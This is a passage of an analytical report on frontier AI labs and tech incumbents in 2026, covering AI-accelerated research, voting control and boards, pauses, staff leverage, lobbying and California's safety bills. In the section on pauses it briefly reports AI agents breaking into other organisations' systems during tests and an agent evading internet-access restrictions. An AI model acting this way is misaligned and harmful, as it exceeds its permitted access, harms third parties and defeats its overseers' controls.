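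METR's estimate is higher because AI can also help with work that people lead. It put the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three, according to Mowshowitz. He thought this made it unreasonable for Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold for speeding up research. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra did meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and called it its first externally released model at that level, as quoted on thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Each company sets its own threshold, so their conclusions don't show which has the more capable model.

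Faster research doesn't necessarily create a self-sustaining loop. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop and makes research 1.9 times as fast. If the next generation needs twice as much research, it will take 12.6 months, and progress will slow slightly. If it needs only 1.5 times as much, it will take 9.5 months, and progress will accelerate. Progress accelerates only if AI's usefulness to research grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, and nobody has reliably measured whether it does.

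There are several reasons to doubt that such a loop has begun. Between September 2024 and June 2026 the frontier rose in nearly a straight line on Epoch AI's index, whereas a loop should make it curve upwards. Companies also kept catching up with one another. If a loop had been speeding up the leader's research, Google should have fallen further behind during 2026, but it went from seventh place to first in under two months. Models also still make mistakes of judgement. In an exercise with biologists, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 often overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work. Although the exercise was in biology, a system that can't recognise a new idea would also need people to choose its projects in AI research.

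This evidence is weaker for the most recent months. Epoch's trend line stops in June, before Anthropic reported its 26%. Globaia has since put the frontier at 174, close to the top of the range that Epoch's trend predicted for the end of 2026. That could be an early sign of acceleration, or it could be due to an unusually good model or a change in how Epoch calculates the scores. A loop could also exist inside a company for some time before it affected a released model.

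A rival's speed matters as much as the leader's. If Anthropic worked 1.9 times as fast as before while a competitor gained nothing from AI, a three-month lead would grow to about 14 months within a year. If the competitor worked 1.7 times as fast as before, the lead would grow to only about four and a half months. The second case is more realistic because every frontier developer can use its own models for research, unless one company finds something that the others can't reproduce.

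### Could more computing power overcome a lead?

Today a lab's advantage comes partly from its researchers, who are scarce and take years to train. If AI did the research, a company with more chips could run more copies of a model instead of hiring more researchers, and Alphabet, which owns the most chips, would benefit most.

How quickly an incumbent could catch up depends on how much the extra copies of its model speed up research. Imagine that it has twice as many chips for research as a lab that is three months ahead, and that their models are otherwise equally useful as researchers. If twice the chips doubled its research speed, the incumbent would catch up in three months. If they made it only 40% faster, it would need seven and a half months, and if they made it 10% faster, two and a half years. Even a 10% speedup is conceivable, because a thousand copies of a model may duplicate one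 another's work or wait for the same long training run to finish.

The lab's better model would also speed up its research. If this made the lab 40% faster, it would cancel out the incumbent's 40% gain from its chips, and the gap wouldn't close. The incumbent would probably have to start close behind for its computing power to be decisive.

Google's recent progress is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. Google DeepMind used about as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, so an advantage in computing power alone can't explain the rise of Gemini 4. Meta has bought enormous numbers of chips without taking the lead on Epoch's index. Money and hardware evidently haven't been enough so far, although automated research might supply some of what those companies lacked.

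An incumbent with a weak model would find it harder to begin. It could rent a better one from a lab, but the lab might refuse to let a competitor use it for research. OpenAI has already strengthened its protection against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Microsoft is partly an exception because its agreement with OpenAI gave it access to the lab's technology.

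An incumbent would also have to take chips away from profitable uses. Alphabet could move some from advertising or cloud customers, but it would lose revenue and might have to break contracts. A lab could respond by renting more chips, if its suppliers still had some and were willing to rent them out. If Alphabet did overtake the labs this way, no cloud provider could cut it off, and it wouldn't need to sell access to its best model to pay for its chips.

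## Who can overrule or remove the people in charge?

In most large companies the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Of the four incumbents and two labs compared here, only Microsoft and Amazon work this way in practice. At Alphabet and Meta the founders can outvote all other shareholders. A charitable foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's.

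### Votes and board seats

| Company | Largest block of votes | Smallest group that can choose most of the board |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about 52% | Two people |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | One person |
| Microsoft | No controlling shareholder | Many shareholders acting together |
| Amazon | No controlling shareholder | Many shareholders acting together |
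| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which alone appoints directors | Five of the Foundation's eight directors, if a simple majority is enough |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, 50.1% through one special share | The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Dual-class shares give some holders, usually founders, a larger share of the votes than of the company. Alphabet and Meta both have Class A shares with one vote and Class B shares with ten. In a company with only these two classes, a founder who owned all the Class B shares could outvote everyone else with just over 9% of the company's shares. Alphabet also has shares with no votes, which lower the threshold further. Its insiders hold 58.9% of the votes with 6.9% of the shares. The founders' percentages in the table come from PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* and *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK,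 INC.)*, two shareholder proposals for equal voting. PRI is a network of investors.

Page and Brin have a majority of Alphabet's votes only when they vote together. Neither is chief executive, but they could replace the board if it refused to dismiss Sundar Pichai, who holds that job. All three stood for election to the board's ten seats in June 2026, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). All ten shareholder proposals at the same meeting failed.

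Mark Zuckerberg alone controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, and he is also its chairman and chief executive. If the directors dismissed him, he could vote them out and return.

Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, holds far less than a majority of Amazon's votes. Even small shareholders can sometimes put pressure on such a company. In 2013 ValueAct, an investment fund with less than 1% of Microsoft's shares, pushed for changes there. Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, announced his retirement that August, and a week later Microsoft agreed to offer the fund a board seat. ValueAct may not have caused his departure, but a fund of that size could not have threatened Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta.

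### What Meta's other shareholders want

At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, the other shareholders together could not have passed anything Mark Zuckerberg opposed. Meta (2026) reported that 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares were present. Class B shares carry ten votes each, so the total was 5.18 billion votes. About 3.42 billion of them were Zuckerberg's, according to CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results*, which left everyone else with 34%.

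If Zuckerberg voted against each shareholder proposal, dividing its overall support by 0.34 gives a rough figure for its support among the other votes.

| Proposal | Support among all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 80% |
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 78% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 59% |
| Oversee the use of data for AI | 10.2% | 30% |
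| Study linking executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 10% |

Meta's other shareholders wanted more say, but Zuckerberg's votes alone defeated the top three proposals, including one that would have made it easier to see how often he overrules them. Meta won't hold its next vote on executive pay until 2028, according to PRI's *Annual Vote Regarding Executive Pay at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

But the proposals on AI data and child safety would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. By the same method, about 81% of the other votes were for re-electing him. Equal voting would therefore let shareholders remove him if they turned against him, but most currently support him and show little interest in restraining Meta's AI work.

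Their priorities can also change from year to year. In 2025 a human rights proposal at Meta won more than 46% of the independent votes, according to a count by its supporters published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of mostly religious investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject. The settlement came from a legal threat, after shareholders' votes had been unable to make Meta resolve the concerns.

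### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a charity and reorganised in October 2025. Its business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the business's directors and can remove them.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, identified the most important concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they make decisions about safety and security. The Foundation must approve those decisions and can halt the release of a model. The coalition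 still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but much better than the company's original plan.

On paper, this is the strongest power over AI releases that any outside body holds at the six companies, but the Foundation is hardly an outside body. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* reports that all the Foundation's directors were also to sit on the company's board, to keep the two organisations aligned. A director who had approved a release at the company would therefore have to change their mind to stop it at the Foundation. Altman is one of the Foundation's eight directors, and OpenAI describes the other seven as independent. The Foundation isn't known to have blocked a model.

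OpenAI filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026 without setting a date. The filing was confidential, so the public couldn't see whether the Foundation's rights would survive the listing unchanged. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two members of another coalition of critics, called on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to get involved. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI would soon have to publish its first report under the restructuring agreements.

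### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with five classes of shares, only one of which it offered to the public. Two individual shares give their holders most of the control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one and elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and on the remaining three directors. Any four of the founders can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

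Each founder also owns ordinary shares with 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*. Adding seven of these holdings to the special share gives the group about 61% of the votes, almost exactly what Zuckerberg has alone at Meta. But the founders' votes elect less than half of Anthropic's board, while Zuckerberg's elect all of Meta's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also needs three of his colleagues to agree, though one of them is his sister Daniela, the company's president.

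Anthropic created the trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. Under the original plan, the trust would elect one of five directors at first and three later, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees have included experts in AI safety and national security, and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke has joined them. They choose their own successors. They can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained, but they can replace directors until the board is willing to dismiss him.

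Mowshowitz, who read the whole prospectus, says Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the company's trust. He concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic for as long as they stayed. He also thought the trust looked better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

The trust has been slow to use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, reports that Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026 and that the trust hadn't replaced him five months later. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei entitled to break most ties. For at least those five months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others, although the trust had the right to choose a majority.

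The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that Anthropic also uses an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. However, the founders' special share disappears once most of them have gone, and the trust then becomes the dominant power. The board will also divide into three groups whose terms end in different years, which will slow a hostile takeover but also make it harder for shareholders to replace a bad board.

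### The five days in which OpenAI's board lost

The best test of such powers so far came in November 2023. OpenAI's charity already controlled its business, and the charity's board had six members: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They made Mira Murati, the head of technology, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

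Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to bring Altman back. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them.

By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in dismissing Altman. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who dismissed him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and only D'Angelo is still on the board.

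Toner later gave examples of what the directors had meant, saying that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The new board hired a law firm to investigate. The firm attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown of trust and found that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

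Nobody successfully disputed the OpenAI directors' right to dismiss Altman, but the directors lost because the staff could all leave for Microsoft. The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. The directors explained so little that employees had almost no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. If the board had been able to give a public account of serious misconduct, it might have kept enough of the staff to survive.

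Anthropic's trustees would face a harder task than OpenAI's board in one respect, because Anthropic's founders and employees have a formal way to overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to destroy the company to reverse its board's decision.

### Musk's attempt in court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, sued to remove Altman and undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business. In May 2026 a federal jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*).

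The result left Altman in charge without settling whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. It also shows that a donor who waits can do little to hold a charity to its mission. The two attorneys general negotiated before the conversion was complete and got much more from OpenAI than Musk did.

### Does a mission restrain leaders or justify them?

Sutskever's 2017 warning about an "AGI dictatorship" is an example of a colleague trying to restrain the people in charge. Musk wanted control of a proposed for-profit company, and Sutskever argued that nobody should have that much power, even if they promised not to use it. In the same email he asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him. The shared mission gave Sutskever grounds to challenge both men, and Musk left the board a few months later.

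But the same fear gave OpenAI's founders a reason to seek power themselves, by building AGI before Google did. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI in 2020 with a different view of safety and started another competitor. Both times, people who considered a race dangerous added a leading competitor to it because they trusted themselves more than whoever was ahead.

Anthropic uses the same reasoning to defend founder control, telling investors that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as Protos quoted. They may well be, but an investor or citizen who came to doubt it would not have enough votes to act on that doubt. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, according to The Straits Times. This weakens their financial motive to take risks but does not reduce any attachment to power.

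When OpenAI announced its confidential IPO filing, Altman published an argument that AI should be widely shared and not in the hands of a few companies or governments, as Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported. A principle like this restrains a company only if somebody can enforce it. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, so most of the people its mission is supposed to benefit can't.

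Incumbents also make moral commitments. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, after its employees protested against a military contract. It removed the promise from its published principles in February 2025. Page and Brin didn't need anyone's permission to do this, and neither did Anthropic when it weakened its best-known commitment a year later.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic had pledged to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

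A serious argument for the change is that if a careful lab stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will soon have the best models and the pause will not have made the world safer. But the condition is hard to meet. Even when Anthropic was ahead in September, its lead over OpenAI was too small to be certain. Any competitor could also make the same argument, and if they all did, none would stop first.

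Both labs nevertheless paused some work that summer after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. For two weeks, OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

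OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training evaded restrictions on its internet access, the company paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after announcing the pause, so it must have resumed at least some of the work by then. Meta also said in September that it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, so labs with a mission aren't the only companies that make such decisions.

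These pauses are evidence of restraint, because they cost money and no law required them. They are weaker evidence that a company would give up its position, because each followed an embarrassing failure and the company decided for itself when to start again. A two-week pause is also short compared with the six or seven months that OpenAI has sometimes led the frontier.

Amodei has called for a much longer delay. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, he wrote that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A company that stopped alone for a year would probably fall behind every serious competitor. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic therefore made clear in its prospectus that it would not slow down by itself. He also found that its business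 plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals without it.

On the day of the listing, Amodei made what sounded like a stronger promise. He said Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", take as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe, and resist business and political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This contradicts the prospectus if he meant that Anthropic was willing to fall behind its competitors, but not if he meant only that it would hold back a particular unsafe model and otherwise keep up. The prospectus is the better guide to Anthropic's plans because investors can sue if it is misleading.

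### Disclosure and outside evaluators

A stock-market listing forces a company to disclose a lot about itself. In early October, loops complained that the governing agreement of Anthropic's trust was secret and had to guess how shareholders might override the trust. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out the powers of all five share classes. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that once a company is public, "people are checking your balance sheet". The four incumbents have met these disclosure requirements for years, while OpenAI could still file confidentially in 2026.

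Outsiders can't learn from financial disclosures what an unreleased model can do. Alphabet must publish how many votes Page and Brin have, but not the capabilities of a model that only its own engineers use. Evaluators with access to internal models are more useful for this risk than accountants. Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators permanently, without waiting for the rest of the industry, and Altman has promised that OpenAI will do the same.

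Outside evaluators could find a dangerous capability months before the public knew about the model. But they couldn't stop the company from using the model, and a company that lets them in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. They would be most useful if they reported to somebody with formal power. At OpenAI, the Foundation could halt a release after a bad report, and at Anthropic, the trust could replace directors who ignored one. At Meta, the evaluators would report to a board that Zuckerberg can replace.

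### What happens when AI replaces the staff?

Employees are often the first to know about misconduct, and companies have tried to keep them quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped these terms after journalists revealed them. Meta's staff are in an equally difficult position. Frances Haugen had to copy internal documents and leave the company before she could tell the US Senate in 2021 that Zuckerberg was accountable only to himself.

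Refusing to work has sometimes been more effective. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Protest has since become riskier. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after demonstrations against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

AI weakens the leverage that staff have from being able to walk out. The share of its output that a company loses in a walkout is roughly the share of staff who leave multiplied by the share of work that people still do. If half the staff of a lab walk out, the lab loses about half its output when people do all the work, but less when AI does some of it.

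| Work that AI does alone | Output the lab loses |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 26% | 37% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 98% | 1% |

The second row uses the share of research that Anthropic says Claude led in August 2026. People still supervised that work, so the true loss would be larger. Employees at the labs therefore still have most of their leverage. Under the conditions in the last row, a chief executive could ignore a walkout.

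Even then, a few people might remain essential, such as the engineers who control access to the most powerful models. Each would have more leverage than an ordinary employee has today, but a leader could choose 20 loyal engineers much more easily than 2,000. Fewer people would also see what the systems were doing, so fewer could blow the whistle.

Automation could also help a board dismiss a popular leader. If AI had done most of OpenAI's work in 2023, the employees' threat to resign would have been much weaker, and the directors might have prevailed. But this would have depended on the AI following the board's instructions. If it had followed Altman's instead, or if only he had the credentials to run it, he could have kept control of the AI doing most of the company's work even after the directors formally dismissed him.

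Anthropic's formal rules make employees a check on the founders, who need employees' support to overrule the trust. If the company replaced most of its staff with AI, the founders might need to persuade only a small group who had worked closely with them for years.

### Are the labs really less accountable?

Shareholders control the boards of Microsoft and Amazon, but at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can overrule everyone else. Meta is therefore an exception to the usual claim that incumbents answer to shareholders and regulators while labs answer to their founders. Sam Altman has no comparable block of votes at OpenAI, whose board has already dismissed him once. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei needs the support of three other founders to win a shareholder vote, and a trust he doesn't formally control chooses most of the board. Elon Musk's position at SpaceX is closer to Zuckerberg's, since the company's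 listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times.

The labs' checks on their leaders are weaker in a crisis than those of diversified companies. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman but had to reinstate him within five days, and Anthropic's trust left vacant the board seat it needed for a majority. Microsoft's board could almost certainly replace Satya Nadella without disrupting daily operations. A diversified company has older businesses and hundreds of thousands of staff, so it depends less on one leader's popularity with a few hundred researchers.

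Microsoft's shareholders could remove a chief executive who misused AI, but they could also remove one who gave up profits by refusing to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's founders and Zuckerberg could refuse without shareholders removing them. This protection gives a good leader more freedom to be cautious, but it also makes a bad one harder to stop. It is therefore more dangerous when one person has it than when several people must agree.

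Anthropic's arrangement is also due to change as its founders leave. At Meta, some investors have asked the company to phase out unequal voting rights over seven years, but they can't get this without Zuckerberg's consent.

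## Which companies have more influence over lawmakers?

Diversified incumbents spend much more than focused labs on lobbying the American government, though the labs' spending is growing faster. The incumbents also seem to have better access to the White House. But neither kind of company reliably gets its way. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws that the four incumbents wanted, and California passed a safety law that only Anthropic among the six companies had endorsed.

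### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. The table gives the sums in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change in 2025 | 2026 so far | First half of 2026 compared with first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 24 | About 26 | Up 8% | 19.0 (to September) | Down 5% |
| Amazon | 17.9 | Slightly less | Slightly down | 4.4 (to March) | No half-year figure |
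| Alphabet | 14.9 | 16.6 | Up 12% | 9.4 (to June) | Up 21% |
| Microsoft | 10.3 | 10.1 | Down 2% | 5.6 (to June) | Up 8% |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 | Up 70% | 3.8 (to September) | Nearly doubled |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 3.1 | More than quadrupled | 5.6 (to September) | Nearly tripled |

Most of the figures for Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI come from the campaign group Issue One's reviews of the filings, including *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Those for Meta and Anthropic come mainly from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). For the third quarter of 2026, Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the labs' figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron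 USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The 2024 figures for Amazon and Anthropic are less certain because they come from PowerMap (2026), a website whose total for Meta conflicts with Issue One's.

Anthropic is quickly catching up with Meta in lobbying spending. Meta spent nearly six times as much in the third quarter of 2025 and less than three times as much a year later.

Some of the incumbents' spending is unrelated to AI. In early 2026, Microsoft lobbied on tax and software patents, and Meta and Google lobbied on children's online safety. The filings list subjects but not the amount spent on each. However, Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counted almost $130 million of AI-related lobbying in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google in the lead. The incumbents therefore seem to outspend the labs even on AI alone.

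The European Union's transparency register doesn't allow a close comparison with these figures, because companies declare their costs in broad annual bands and each uses its own financial year.

Lobbying spending can also rise because a company is in trouble. Anthropic set a lobbying record in the first quarter of 2026, while it was in a dispute with the Pentagon. It set another in the second quarter, when the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took its models offline. Its spending reflects how much it needed from Washington and doesn't measure how much it got.

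### What the filings leave out

Lawmakers who don't understand a technology have to ask people who do, often the people who sell it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony. She found that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and used their account of AI to make some kinds of regulation seem unworkable or even un-American. Her study interprets the testimony and can't show that it changed any senator's vote.

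Expertise gives labs influence that they don't have to buy, because senators have few other people to ask about what the next model will be able to do. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both testified before the Senate in 2023, when each company spent less than $300,000 on lobbying, according to PowerMap.

Companies also hire people whom officials already know. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reported that in 2025 some AI companies hired people with close ties to the Trump administration. In January 2026, Meta made Dina Powell McCormick, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, its president. A lobbying report wouldn't show the value of her contacts, and a salary is small compared with what Meta spends on lobbying.

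Incumbents' leaders have succeeded in getting direct access to the White House. Issue One reported that the White House put Mark Zuckerberg, the heads of Nvidia and Oracle, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on its AI advisory council, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also said that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai from testifying to the Senate about child safety in July 2026. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had pledged money for the president's new ballroom. Issue One treats such access as something the companies bought, but the timing alone doesn't prove that. Meta says it doesn't expect anything in return for its campaign contributions.

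OpenAI has its own access to President Trump. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Trump's political committee. Anthropic has had a much worse relationship with the administration, although its leaders and those of OpenAI, Google and Meta all joined the White House agreement on self-regulation in September 2026.

Jobs and buildings used to be diversified technology companies' safest form of influence. A legislator is reluctant to offend a company building a large data centre in the district, and these companies own far more data centres than labs do. In 2026 many voters turned against data centres because they use so much electricity. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Democrats in Texas and Ohio used the issue to defeat Republicans who held office. A new data centre may still win over a governor who wants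 the tax revenue, but legislators can now lose votes over it.

### The 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees fought over AI policy before the congressional elections of November 2026. They worked mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to federal candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
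| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, about $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million to its sister group, Public First Action; Dario Amodei and others |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

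The aims and the Andreessen and Horowitz donations come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The figure for the Brockmans comes from *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), and Anthropic's donation from *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations* (Wilkins, 2026).

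Leading the Future's win rate of 85%, compared with Public First's 59%, mostly reflects its choice of candidates. If a committee backs 48 people who each have a 95% chance of winning, about 46 of them will win even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The Intercept found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

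The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore punished an opponent without getting a friendlier nominee, though other legislators may still have noticed that opposing the industry could hurt their own campaigns.

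In November, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so her defeat doesn't show that the money hurt her. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds, who won in Florida but publicly supported state AI regulation.

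The most important winning candidate Public First supported may be Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's main AI safety bills and will sit in the House of Representatives. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

OpenAI isn't among Leading the Future's named donors, and the $25 million was the Brockmans' own money. After the New York primary, Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million because so many OpenAI employees objected. The staff could restrain him because OpenAI still needs them. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

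Meta set up its own committees. One of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged tens of millions of dollars for AI-friendly state candidates, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). A second concentrated on California. Focusing on state races makes sense if Meta expects states to write most of the rules, but it means that counts of congressional races leave these candidates out. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as Leading the Future and Public First combined.

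### California's two safety bills

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support the bill only with changes, and it got several of them. In August Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had done harm. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that Congress should regulate frontier models. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, which Meta said would discourage developers from releasing open models. Amazon and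 Microsoft were less prominent, but trade associations that represent them campaigned against it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them for anything risky. Anthropic had secured changes to the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta got the veto they wanted. It is uncertain how much their lobbying contributed, because several Democratic members of Congress had also asked Newsom to veto the bill.

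Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which relies on disclosure. His first draft protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster. After experts appointed by Newsom recommended more transparency, Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A draft that summer also required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final version did not.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI had instead asked Governor Newsom to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI got a small part of this, because the law lets California accept equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it that month.

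SB 53's full duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold and negligible for one as large as Alphabet. SB 53 passed partly because it required much less than SB 1047 would have, so Anthropic succeeded in getting a modest law.

### The attempts to override state laws

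In March 2025 OpenAI proposed relief from state AI rules for companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years.

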